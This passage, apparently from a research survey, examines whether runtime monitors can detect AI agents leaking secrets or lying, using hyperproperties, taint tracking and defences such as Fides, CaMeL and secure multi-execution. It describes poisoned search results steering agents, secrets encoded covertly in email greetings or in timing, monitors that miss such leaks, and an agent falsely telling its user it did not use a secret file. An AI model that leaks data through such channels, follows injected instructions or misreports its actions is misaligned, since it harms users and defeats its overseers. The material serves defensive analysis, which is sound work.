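Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced the general concept of a hyperproperty in *Hyperproperties*. Like a trace property, a system can be described as a set of traces, which contains all the runs it can produce. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it specifies which systems comply rather than which runs do.

Clarkson and Schneider extend safety and liveness to hyperproperties and prove that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. Alpern and Schneider had proved the equivalent result for trace properties. For a hyperproperty, a monitor's evidence is a finite set of finite traces, which can grow when an existing run continues or a new run starts. If a system violates a safety hyperproperty, some finite set of finite traces is enough to prove the violation, and no continuation or new run can undo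 it. With a liveness hyperproperty, any finite set of finite traces can still grow into one that complies.

A hyperproperty is k-safety if at most k finite traces are enough to prove any violation. The approval rule from earlier sections is 1-safety, because one run with an unapproved payment proves a violation. Noninterference, in the form given below, is 2-safety. "The agent never makes more than two different opening offers for the same part" is 3-safety, because it takes three runs with three different opening offers to violate it.

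Clarkson and Schneider also mention service level agreements, which often limit an average. Suppose the agent's average time to answer a supplier, over all its runs, must be below an hour. Whatever the average is after a hundred runs, enough later runs could move it to either side of the limit. If the number of runs has no limit, a monitor can therefore never give a final verdict.

### Comparing runs in a formula

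LTL describes one run at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues added names for runs and called the result HyperLTL. In HyperLTL, ∀π means "for every run π" and ∃π means "for some run π". A subscript shows which run a fact belongs to. An ordinary LTL formula is the special case with a single ∀.

Let in be the supplier's latest email and out the agent's reply to it. Noninterference then becomes:

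∀π. ∀π′. (out_π = out_π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′)

In any two runs, the agent's replies must match as long as the supplier's emails match. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) uses this form of requirement. Runs A and B violate the requirement at the first reply, and no later event can undo the violation.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner write a similar requirement as G(in_π = in_π′) → G(out_π = out_π′), which means that if the inputs always agree, the outputs must always agree. This version would be a poor choice for the office, although it looks equivalent. A supplier will probably reply differently to an offer of 40 than to an offer of 30. Once the replies differ, the "if" part is false and the formula holds, even though the leak caused the difference. While both runs continue, the supplier's emails may still diverge, so a monitor can never report a violation.

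Both formulas compare runs step by step, so someone must decide which steps correspond. If the agent opens the secret file twice in one run and once in another, its first email may be the fourth event in one log and the third in the other. Macedo and Pacheco therefore require the two runs to be aligned on their public events. The office can do the same by comparing the first reply in one run with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. The comparison then misses any difference in how long the agent took, from which the supplier might learn something.

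### Two runs can prove a violation, but no number proves compliance

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that no finite set of runs can confirm a HyperLTL formula that contains only "for every" quantifiers, unless the formula is trivially true. Suppose a monitor has observed a million negotiations and no two of them conflict. Because the formula isn't trivially true, some pair of runs would violate it. Adding that pair to the million runs produces a set that violates the formula, so the million runs alone do not confirm it. The argument assumes that the monitor has no information about the agent and must treat every run as possible.

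The opposite holds for formulas with only "for some" quantifiers. Two runs can confirm that "the agent sometimes answers the same email in two different ways", but no finite number of runs can refute it.

Even when a violation is detectable in principle, the monitor needs to see two runs it can compare. If the supplier in run B had worded its email differently, the two runs would not have been comparable. The monitor must also store old runs, because any of them could conflict with the next one. A thousand runs form 499,500 pairs. Finkbeiner and colleagues reduce the storage and the number of comparisons by analysing the formula in advance. If a rule requires all runs to have identical outputs, the monitor can store only the first run and compare every later run with it. Noninterference requires more memory, because the monitor must store the agent's replies for each different series of supplier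 emails.

### When every run needs a partner

Noninterference in this form is too strict for a system that makes random choices. If the agent sometimes offers 40 and sometimes 41 under the same limit, a run with each offer together violate the formula, even though the secret made no difference.

Macedo and Pacheco use a model of a conference system to show the problem. In the model, an editor decides on articles after reading their reviews. If the editor always follows the most favourable review, noninterference holds. If the editor may follow any review, noninterference fails, even for a reviewer who can see all the reviews. No secret has leaked, because the editor's free choice explains the difference.

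Generalized noninterference allows for such choices. It requires that for any two possible runs, there is a third possible run with the public events of the first and the secret inputs of the second. If the supplier receives an offer of 40 in one run and the limit is 35 in another, then a run with both that offer and that limit must be possible. The editor who may follow any of the article's reviews meets this requirement, but an editor who may also follow reviews of other, confidential articles does not.

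The requirement concerns only which offers are possible, not how likely they are. An agent could satisfy it by offering 40 in 99% of runs under the high limit and 1% of runs under the low one, although the supplier could then infer a great deal about the limit from the offer. Detecting that kind of leak requires statistics on how often the agent makes each offer under each limit.

Opacity has a similar form. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, discuss a version in which every run must look, from outside, like some run that began in a non-secret state. An office version could require that every run look to the supplier like some run in which the agent never opened the secret file:

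∀π. ∃π′. G(seen_π = seen_π′ ∧ ¬read_π′)

Here, seen is what the supplier observes at a step, and read means the agent opens the secret file at that step. We call π′ the partner of π. A run in which the agent never opens the file can be its own partner, but any other run needs a different run as its partner.

### Why a monitor cannot settle the partner rule

Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, worked out exactly when a monitor can handle formulas of the form ∀π. ∃π′. G F, where F compares the two runs at a single step. (This F is a name for the comparison, not the operator "eventually".) Their theorem uses two conditions:

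- F is reflexive if every possible step matches itself.
- F is serial if every possible step matches at least one possible step, which may be a different one.

The formula is not monitorable if and only if F is serial and not reflexive. "Monitorable" has its usual meaning, except that the monitor sees a finite set of finite runs instead of a single prefix. The opacity rule meets both conditions. F is not reflexive because a step at which the agent opens the secret file does not match itself. F is serial because, for every step, there could be another that looks the same to the supplier and at which the agent does not open the file.

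To see why no verdict is possible, take any finite set of observed runs.

The monitor can't report a violation, because the missing partners may still appear. Since F is serial, choosing a matching step for each step of a run always gives that run a partner. If the system goes on to produce every conceivable run, it will produce all these partners and the formula will hold.

The monitor can't report compliance either. Since F is not reflexive, some step v does not match itself. The observed runs could continue until they are all the same length and then all take v as their next step. Because v doesn't match v, no run would then have a partner, and the formula would be false. If the observed runs have already ended, a new run can still make the formula false. For example, the agent might open the secret file and then send an email unlike any in the log.

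Both conditions are necessary. If F is reflexive, every run is its own partner and the formula is trivially true, which is why "For every run, there is a run with the same emails" fails as a privacy rule. If F is not serial, some step matches nothing, so a single run that contains it proves a violation. Stucki and colleagues don't consider such a rule a proper hyperproperty, because refuting it doesn't require comparing runs.

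### How the runs reach the monitor

The impossibility proof works only if there could be more runs or longer ones. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways a monitor may receive its runs.

| Input model | Office example | HyperLTL rules that may be monitorable | Difficulty of deciding whether a given rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: a fixed number of runs, all at once | Five copies of the agent negotiate side by side | Rules of any form | PSPACE-complete |
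| Bounded sequence: one run after another, up to a known maximum | The agent will conduct at most 200 negotiations | Rules of any form | PSPACE-complete |
| Unbounded sequence: one run after another, with no maximum | The agent negotiates indefinitely | Rules with only "for every" or only "for some", and hardly any that mix them | PSPACE-complete for rules that do not mix them |

A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, which here is the length of the formula. The upper limits in the last column may be too optimistic. Finkbeiner and colleagues rely on a polynomial-memory algorithm for ordinary LTL, whereas *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, reports only that the LTL problem is PSPACE-hard and that exponential memory is enough. In either case, an engineer has to solve the problem only once per formula,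 before monitoring starts.

With five parallel copies, the monitor can report a violation of the opacity rule. If one copy opens the secret file and then sends an email that no other copy sends at the same step, it has no partner, and there is no sixth copy that could be one. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build such monitors automatically. In one example, whenever event a occurs in one run, it must also occur in another run at the same step. If three runs begin with a, b and b, the monitor can report a violation after one step. For rules with no open-ended "eventually", the monitors catch every violation and never give a wrong verdict, even when a rule mixes "for every" with "for some". For a somewhat smaller group of rules, each run can have its own monitor, and the monitors exchange messages.

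Limiting the number of runs lets the monitor reach a verdict, partly by changing the requirement it checks. After the last of 200 negotiations, the monitor can check whether each run has a partner among the other 199. But the office wanted to know whether the agent could have produced a partner. An agent may comply with the original rule and still fail this check because a partner didn't happen to occur in those 200 runs.

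Storing a log more compactly can make it much slower to check. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner compare two compact formats: a tree, which stores the shared beginnings of runs once, and an acyclic graph, which also merges shared endings. Checking a tree takes memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the log, however often the formula switches between "for every" and "for some". For an acyclic graph, checking a formula with even one switch, such as generalized noninterference, is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

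### Adding a model of the program

Stucki and colleagues call a monitor "black-box" if it treats every run as possible. A "gray-box" monitor has an approximate model of the runs the system can produce, so it may be able to determine that the system will never produce a second run that the requirement needs but the monitor has not seen.

They test the idea on data minimality, the principle that a program should collect only the data it uses. Their version applies to programs that collect inputs from several sources. It requires that, for any two different values of one input, some choice of the other inputs makes the outputs differ. An auction program that returns the highest bid complies, because any two different values of one bid lead to different results if the other bids are low enough. The function g(x, y) = x doesn't comply, because it never uses y.

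Suppose a monitor sees g return 1 on the inputs (1, 1) and again on (1, 2). Changing y from 1 to 2 made no difference, but a black-box monitor can't rule out that it would matter for some other x. The gray-box monitor proceeds as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, a tool runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. It records each path through the code, the condition for taking that path and the resulting output. This is called symbolic execution.
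2. The monitor collects real runs until two of them have different values for the same input, here y = 1 and y = 2.
3. It asks a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, whether any x would make the outputs for y = 1 and y = 2 differ.
4. If the solver proves that there is no such x, the monitor reports a violation. If the solver finds one, the monitor moves on to other pairs. If the solver can't decide, the verdict is "inconclusive".

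For g, the solver finds that no x works, so the violation is final. The real runs make this easier to solve because they leave only two values of y to consider. No program can decide in advance, for all other programs, whether they are data-minimal.

This method can't confirm compliance when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Stucki and colleagues prove that, in this case, a monitor can always still reach a verdict only if the program violates the rule. Even with a perfect model of the program, a monitor may be unable to reach a verdict in practice. For example, a deterministic program has only one possible future, so whether it will halt is already settled, but no monitor can work this out for every program.

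The alarms are reliable only if the model includes everything the program can do. If the model leaves out a real run, the solver may fail to find a partner that exists, and the monitor then raises a false alarm. If the model includes impossible runs, the solver may accept one of them as a partner, and the monitor then misses a violation.

If engineers have a complete model with finitely many states, they can check the rule by model checking, without waiting for any runs. *OmegaHyper* (2026) explains that this is always possible for HyperLTL, but each further switch between "for every" and "for some" can add another exponential to the computation required. Most published test problems have at most one switch. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, study a method that needs less computation and treats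 the check as a game. One player builds a run step by step, while the other tries to build a partner run. If the second player has a strategy that always succeeds, the system complies. If not, the system may still comply, since the second player may have failed only because it couldn't foresee the first player's later moves.

### Constructing the missing run

Chalupa and colleagues generalise gray-box monitoring by distinguishing observed runs from constructed ones. The engineer supplies a generator, which is a function that takes an observed run and returns a set of runs to compare it with. For the opacity rule, monitoring would work like this:

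1. The engineer rewrites "there is a run π′ of the system" as "there is a run π′ among those that the generator returns for π".
2. When the monitor observes a run, it passes the run to the generator. If the run is still in progress, the generator works from the prefix. As the prefix grows, the generator may extend the runs it has returned but may not withdraw them.
3. The monitor looks for a partner among the constructed runs.
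4. If there is none, and none can still develop, it reports a violation.

The rewritten rule contains only a "for every" quantifier over observed runs, so the monitor no longer has to wait for the system to produce a partner. Chalupa and colleagues prove that such a rule is monitorable if some finite set of runs can permanently violate it. The monitor still can't confirm compliance, because the next observed run may lack a partner.

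To conclude that a run has a partner, the monitor needs a generator that returns only runs the system can really produce, and to conclude that the run has none, it needs a generator that includes every real run that could be a partner. The generated runs only have to match real runs in the features that the rule compares. For the office rule, those features are what the supplier sees and whether the agent opens the secret file.

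Sometimes a monitor can construct the comparison run from the one it observed, without needing another run from the system. Linearizability, for example, requires that when several processes use a shared queue at once, the results be the same as if they had taken turns in some order. This is also a "for every run there exists another" rule, but the other run is a reordering of the operations in the first. There are finitely many reorderings, so a monitor can check them all. Chalupa and colleagues did this for queues with two processes adding items and two removing them. The check took about 2 seconds when each process performed 200 operations and 25 seconds for 600, and it exceeded the 30-second limit for 800.

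They tested two monitors for generalized noninterference on 30 small C and C++ programs, using 200 observed runs of each program. One monitor looked for the required third run only among those 200. The other used symbolic execution to search the program for it. On at least seven of the 30 programs, the first monitor reported a violation but the second found that the requirement held. These were false alarms of the kind described above, because the program could produce the third run but hadn't done so. The second monitor was also often faster, although on some programs its search took longer than comparing the observed runs.

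Generators also help with rules that a monitor can check without one. In another experiment, a simulated robot moved across a grid of 100 cells towards a secret target, while an observer saw only which area of the grid it was in. The rule was that two runs with the same public instructions must look the same to the observer. A monitor that only watched could need hundreds of runs to find a violation, and it stopped after 2,048. When the instructions listed more than nine areas, it never found a violation within that limit, because two runs hardly ever had the same instructions. A second monitor used a generator to sample more runs with the same instructions as the observed one, and typically found a violation after one or two observed runs.

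An office could build a similar generator by rerunning its agent on the same supplier emails with a different price limit in the file. Every generated run would be a real run of the agent, so a difference in its replies would prove a violation of noninterference in the strict sense, although the cause might be chance rather than the limit. Reruns could also show that a particular run has a partner, but never that it lacks one, since the agent might produce the partner on the next attempt. Proving that no partner exists would require a model that covers everything the agent might do. Engineers can sometimes extract such a model from ordinary code, but so far not from a large language model.

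## Can a monitor decide that an agent leaks no data?

An office that tells its agent not to leak the secret price limit could mean any of several rules, and a monitor can decide only some of them. Suppose the agent reads a file that gives the limit as 50 and then emails the supplier, "We offer 40 a unit".

| Rule | Class | Does the email break it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends nothing to an unapproved address | Safety | No, if the supplier is on the approved list |
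| The agent copies nothing from the secret file into a message | 2-safety, but a monitor can enforce a stricter safety rule instead | No, though a cautious monitor may block it |
| Nothing the supplier sees depends on the secret file | 2-safety | Yes, if a different limit would have led to a different offer |

A monitor can check the address rule, G(send(r, text) → approved(r)), using only the recipient of each message, but the rule doesn't limit what an approved recipient may learn. *DelegateGuard* (2026) tested 26 attacks, of which 18 leaked the secret when the agent was unrestricted and 3 did when it could use only approved destinations. A monitor that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all 26 attacks, but it also blocked four of five harmless cases.

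FlowSeal, the defence in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), combines the two checks. It tracks the sensitive records that the agent reads. It lets the agent send anything, including those records, to a trusted destination, and it blocks all messages to an untrusted one. For any other destination, a separate language model compares the message with the records.

### Following labels

Taint tracking enforces the copying rule. The tracker labels the secret data, gives the same label to anything computed from it, and raises an alarm when labelled data is about to leave. "No labelled value reaches an outgoing message" is a safety property, so a monitor can check it on a single run. This property is stricter than the copying rule because it also forbids sending labelled values that no longer reveal anything about the secret.

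In ordinary programs, trackers follow assignments. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016), work out what this guarantees. If h is secret and l is public, the assignment l := h + 1 copies secret data into l, and the tracker labels l. The following program leaks without any such assignment:

if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2; output l

The output reveals whether h is 0, but the tracker records only a constant going into l. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret affects a decision rather than a value. Explicit secrecy, the criterion that Schoepe and colleagues propose for a correct tracker, does not cover implicit flows. It considers only the assignments and outputs that a run carried out, and requires them to have the same visible effect for every value of the secret. This program passes because one possible run carries out "l := 1; output l", which outputs 1 whatever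 h is, and the commands carried out in the other run always output 2. Trackers that ignore decisions are much easier to build, but they miss these leaks, which is a particular problem when an attacker wrote the code.

A language model has no variable assignments through which a monitor could trace data. The model reads everything in its context, and any token (a word or part of a word) may weakly affect any later one. *GIF* (2026) concludes that full noninterference is too strong a goal for agents built on language models, and proposes measuring how much information flows through the model instead of requiring that none does.

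A tracker can conservatively label every response with the labels of everything in the model's context. It can also search outgoing text for the secret. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for protected values in a fixed set of encodings and acknowledges that this misses paraphrases, translations and fragments. For example, an agent could write a secret limit of 50 as "cinquante" or send the two digits in separate emails.

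*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which audits logs after the run. NeuroTaint mainly looks for the influence of untrusted text on risky tool calls, where the same problem arises. It first compares the meaning of a call's arguments with what the agent read earlier, including in previous sessions. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspect text had been removed or changed. In one example, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an outside address. The search result's words needn't appear in what the agent sends, so only the second test connects the two.

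On 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a tracker modelled on Fides, the defence described below. Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The last test also requires a judgement about a run that never took place, which a log alone can't confirm.

### Fides and CaMeL

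Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed Fides at Microsoft mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It works as follows:

1. Each piece of data has a label that lists who may read it and records whether its source is trusted. Combined data keeps only the readers who may see every part. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text based on both.
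2. Each response from the model gets the combined label of everything in its context.
3. Before a tool call, a program checks the labels. The agent may send data only to people who may read it, and it may take consequential actions only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision.
4. To stop labels from spreading, Fides stores restricted results in variables that the planning model can pass to tools but not read. A separate model without tools can read a variable and answer a question about it. The system can limit that answer to yes or no, which reveals at most one bit.

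If the office's planning model reads the price limit, every later offer has a label that excludes the supplier, so Fides blocks the email even if the limit had no effect on the offer.

On AgentDojo, none of the tested attacks succeeded against Fides with its checks on, while 152 succeeded against a basic agent without them. The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, using the older model GPT-4o:

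| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the loss came from the model's trouble with variables. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking guarantees explicit secrecy, assuming a deterministic model. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from its decisions. Their analysis also leaves out timing and the length of network packets. They reject full noninterference as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret.

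CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses a planner that writes code. It tracks how data and decisions flow through the plan and restricts the agent's actions using capabilities, which are permissions attached to data. According to another survey, also called *SoK*, on attacks that bypass the safeguards of AI agents, CaMeL requires the user's request to be trustworthy and the policies to be correct. The survey adds that information may still escape through side channels such as timing, or through a combination of flows that the policies permit individually.

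### Wording and timing

An agent can also reveal a secret through choices that look innocent. It might open an email with "Hello" or "Dear" and close it with "Regards" or "Best wishes". Six such choices can encode any whole-number limit from 1 to 64. The log contains every word but doesn't show that the greeting is part of a code.

Comparing runs avoids this problem because nobody has to recognise the code. Li and colleagues define leakage by comparing everything that leaves the system, byte for byte, under two different secrets. If the greeting changes with the secret, the outputs differ, as they would if the agent sent a translation or a fragment of the secret.

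The record may omit timing. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) gives two short programs that each leak one secret bit. One runs a long loop only if the bit is 1 and measures how long this takes. The other loops forever if the bit is 0, so its next web request never arrives. The office agent might likewise take longer to answer when the supplier's price is near the limit. The office's log has no timestamps, so even complete logs of a fast answer and a slow one would look the same.

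### What may the output depend on?

The strictest rule would make the negotiation nearly impossible. If the limit is 50 and the supplier asks for 60, the agent should refuse, but a refusal that depends on the limit reveals something about it. Deliberately releasing secret information is called declassification. *Declassification*, a survey by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives the example of a password check, which reveals a little even when it fails, because the attacker learns that one guess was wrong.

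They define what a system may release by stating which secrets an outsider must not be able to tell apart. Suppose a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, and nothing else. Its outputs must be the same for 4 and 6, but may differ for 4 and 7. The office could let the supplier learn only whether the limit is at least 45. Limits of 46 and 80 would then have to produce the same emails.

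Repeated releases can add up. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that reveals at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits to see recovers the whole number over several purchases. A supplier who tries a different price in each negotiation could narrow down the limit in the same way.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies declassification to a scheduling assistant. A user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which slots are free or busy, but not why a slot is busy.

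| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Slots 10 and 11 | Both free | Both free |
| Reason another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is reasonable by itself. But if the offers differ because of the reason, the offer reveals something about the reason.

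To state the rule, let low(t) be the public inputs of run t, hi(t) the sensitive information the agent may read, and obs(t) what it discloses. The declassification function D picks out the part of hi(t) that may affect the disclosure, here whether each slot is free. The function α picks out the parts of the disclosure that the policy covers, such as the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient. An agent complies if the following holds for every two of its runs a and b:

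If low(a) = low(b) and D(hi(a)) = D(hi(b)), then α(obs(a)) = α(obs(b)).

The two runs above have the same request and the same free slots, but the slot offered is different, so together they violate the rule.

### Why one run never shows the violation

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor reads each run separately and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violation of this rule. The proof is short:

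1. Imagine an agent whose only possible run is a. As with noninterference, this agent complies, because a agrees with itself.
2. An alarm on run a would be false for this agent. The monitor has only the run to go on, so it must not raise an alarm on a, whichever agent produced it.
3. The same argument applies to every other run. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm, even for an agent that can produce both a and b.

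The proof applies however intelligent the monitor is and however much detail each log contains. But it assumes that the monitor has no information about the agent's other possible runs, so it doesn't cover a monitor that can also examine the agent's program.

The theorem matters only if the agent has some choice in what it discloses. Suppose the office also requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot and nothing else. The free slots then determine the offer, and a monitor can check it in one run. If all the agent's disclosures can be fixed in this way, the dependence problem disappears, but the agent loses the flexibility that was probably the office's reason for using a language model.

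Like noninterference, this rule is too strict for an agent that makes random choices, such as an assistant that tosses a coin to choose between slots 10 and 11. Pandey and colleagues therefore also consider a probabilistic version. For fixed public inputs and free slots, the probability of each disclosure must not depend on the hidden reason.

A monitor can't decide this version from one run either. An offer of slot 10 could come from the coin-tossing assistant or from one that always offers 10 for an ordinary meeting and 11 for an interview. Only the second assistant leaks data, so whether or not the monitor raises an alarm, it would be wrong for one of them.

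Comparing more runs helps the monitor detect leaks, but can't give certainty. An assistant might offer slot 10 in 50% of runs under one reason and in 50.1% under the other. For any number of runs, some leaky agent behaves so much like a safe one that the monitor can't reliably tell them apart.

### What the study measured

Pandey and colleagues assessed six published defences from their designs, without running them. They divided authorisation failures into eight classes, including actions outside the user's request, disclosures beyond the user's consent and misuse of delegated authority. Asking a person to approve each tool call covers none of these classes. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covers one. RTBAS covers three, CaMeL five, and Fides and SAFEFLOW seven each. None of the six compares two runs or covers the class that includes the scheduling example.

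The counts depend on how the researchers divided the classes and, for Fides, on what counts as a miss. If the planning model read the reasons in the calendar, Fides's cautious labels could block both offers, including the one in run b. Pandey and colleagues don't count this as detection, because such a monitor would reject nearly every message sent after the agent had read the reasons, compliant or not.

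They also tested nine language models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judged ten versions of the scheduling example three times. When shown one action at a time, eight of the nine never blocked anything in the violating runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 violating runs and 1 of 30 harmless runs. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider, every time. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged the violation in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

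The first result is expected from the theorem, since a judge that sees only slot 10 has no evidence of a leak. The second is harder to interpret because the researchers report harmless cases only for the single-action test, so it is unclear how often the judges would wrongly flag a harmless pair. In a version of the example built with LangGraph, a common framework for agents, a guard with several checks also approved every step of both runs. The researchers note that the offers in that version could have differed because of a harmless way of breaking ties.

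Another experiment tested a failure that can be detected from a single run. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure, and the agent, Qwen3-30B, could exceed it through a series of individually acceptable steps. A monitor can detect this by adding up the disclosures, much as it would enforce the spending cap. The agent broke the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, and in none with a guard that tracked the total. The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. The guard that tracked the total blocked none of the 120 runs in two harmless control conditions. A second model, Gemma-4, never broke the limit, even without a guard.

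Finally, the researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 by running it with different hidden information.

| Test | Runs | Failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding data because of a planted instruction | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Sharing more than a narrow consent allows | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Letting the hidden reason affect the slots offered | 80 | 0 | 3.7% |

The bounds apply only to the situations tested, and the first two are weak because ten runs can't rule out a fairly common failure.

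An early analysis of the scheduling test seemed to find a leak. The outputs showed that the model had offered the same slots under both reasons, and that the researchers' software had flagged a difference in phrasing. They dismissed the result because α, as they defined it, covers the slots and not the wording. But if the phrasing did vary with the reason, a recipient who knew the pattern could have used it to learn the reason. An office that worries about hidden signals would need an α that includes the wording, and would then have to handle many more harmless differences.

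### Accepting false alarms or comparing runs

An office can catch every leak of this kind through messages if it accepts false alarms, for instance by blocking every message the agent sends after reading the reasons in the calendar. But the agent could then hardly schedule anything. Staff who reviewed the messages instead would face the same difficulty as the monitor, because one proposed slot doesn't show which slot the agent would have proposed if the calendar had given a different reason.

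It can also audit the agent offline, as in the Sonnet test. The auditor keeps the request and the free slots fixed, varies the reasons and compares the offers. This needs no change to the live system, but it covers only the situations the auditor thinks of, and the results may not hold for the next model.

A monitor can also make the comparison while the agent works. Devriese and Piessens describe an earlier system, TightLip, that does this for ordinary Linux programs. When a program opens a confidential file, TightLip starts a second copy of the program that sees the file with the confidential parts removed. It compares the two copies' requests to the operating system. As long as the requests match, the original continues. At the first difference, TightLip can block the request, stop the program or replace the original with its copy. After that, the two copies may be doing different things,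 so comparing them further is of little use. Two copies of a language-model agent would often differ by chance, probably within the first sentence.

### Running the agent once for each audience

Secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens introduced, also runs several copies but doesn't need to compare them. In the office, it would work like this:

1. The system starts two copies of the agent, a public one and a confidential one.
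2. Both copies receive the supplier's emails. The confidential copy also receives the real secret file, while the public copy gets a placeholder.
3. Only the public copy can send emails to the supplier, and only the confidential copy can report to the manager. The system discards all other outputs.
4. The confidential copy may wait for the public copy, but the public copy never waits for the confidential one.

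The supplier deals only with a copy that never received the limit, so nothing the supplier sees can depend on the limit. This holds for every program, even a malicious one. The fourth step extends the guarantee to timing, because the confidential copy can't delay the public one. Devriese and Piessens prove that the method leaves the outputs unchanged if the program already satisfied noninterference and its normal run ends.

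Secure multi-execution is consistent with the limits on monitoring because it never decides whether the original agent leaks. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that no method can detect violations of noninterference exactly, either from the code or while the program runs. Methods that guarantee security without false alarms therefore change what the program does, and all those known at the time ran it more than once.

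The office may not want that change, because the public copy negotiates without knowing the limit and might offer 60. The office could permit the copy to offer up to a figure that the office is willing to reveal, such as 45. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extended the method to programs that deliberately release some information.

The proofs also cover only deterministic programs. Devriese and Piessens see no fundamental obstacle to extending the method to programs that behave randomly, but they don't prove that it extends. If two copies of a language model produce randomly sampled outputs, the public copy might offer the supplier 40 while the confidential copy reports an offer of 41 to the manager.

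The extra computation is more manageable. In their tests with JavaScript programs and two security levels, running the copies one after the other generally took at least twice as long. Running them in parallel on two processor cores added 2–25% to the time on most tests and 50–100% to memory use. An office would also pay for roughly twice as many calls to the language model.

If the agent has no confidential reports to write, one copy is enough. The scheduling assistant needs only the free and busy slots, so the office can remove the reasons before the agent reads the calendar. *AgentSecBench* (2026) recommends this kind of separation over prompting the model to ignore unauthorised data, since prompting leaves the data where the model can read it.

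*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) similarly keeps raw confidential data away from the model. The model plans with summaries and reference numbers, and a separate trusted program carries out only the exact requests that the policy allows. In the paper's tests under attack, the overall leak rate on AgentLeak, a benchmark for data leaks, was 3.23%, counting both final outputs and internal messages. Summaries can contain confidential information, so someone still has to decide what goes into them.

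Withholding data also rules out some useful behaviour. An assistant that sees only free and busy slots can't suggest moving an ordinary meeting to make room for an urgent one.

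## Can a monitor decide whether a model is honest?

In the morning's trace, the office agent opens the secret file, sends the supplier an offer and then tells its user, "I did not use the secret file." An office that requires honesty could have at least four different requirements in mind, and this statement might meet some of them and break others.

| What "honest" may require | How the statement could break it | What a monitor would need |
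|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | The price limit did affect the offer | A source for the facts |
| The agent does not contradict itself | The agent said earlier that it had used the file | The log |
| The agent says what it believes | The agent believes that it used the file | The agent's belief |
| The agent does not intend to mislead | The agent wants to stop the user from checking the offer | The agent's intention |

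*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) separates truth from honesty by checking each statement against the facts of the environment and, separately, against the speaker's beliefs. A sincere mistake is therefore honest but false, while a lie that happens to be true is still dishonest. The paper treats anything the speaker's beliefs don't support as false rather than unknown, which would make a guess stated as fact dishonest. Intention is a separate question, because an agent can mislead with a true statement. For example, "The supplier never asked about our limit" may be true but wrongly suggest that the supplier knows nothing about the limit.

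How well a monitor can check whether a statement is true depends on what the statement is about. If the agent had said "I did not open the secret file", the monitor could refute it from the log. Checking "I did not use the file" requires comparing the run with another one, because the claim is about whether the file influenced the offer. Checking a claim about the weight of a part requires the manufacturer's data. A promise is as hard to check as the thing promised. A monitor can confirm "I will finish the task" once the task is done, but can never refute it, because the agent might still finish later.

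Contradictions within a run are much easier for a monitor to detect. The rule G(say(p) → G ¬say(¬p)) forbids the agent to assert something and later deny it. This is a safety property, and the monitor can find both statements in the log. But an agent can satisfy the rule by repeating the same falsehood. The rule also has to allow for corrections, or an agent that corrects an honest mistake will violate it. If the agent tells the manager one thing and an auditor another in separate sessions, the monitor has to compare two runs.

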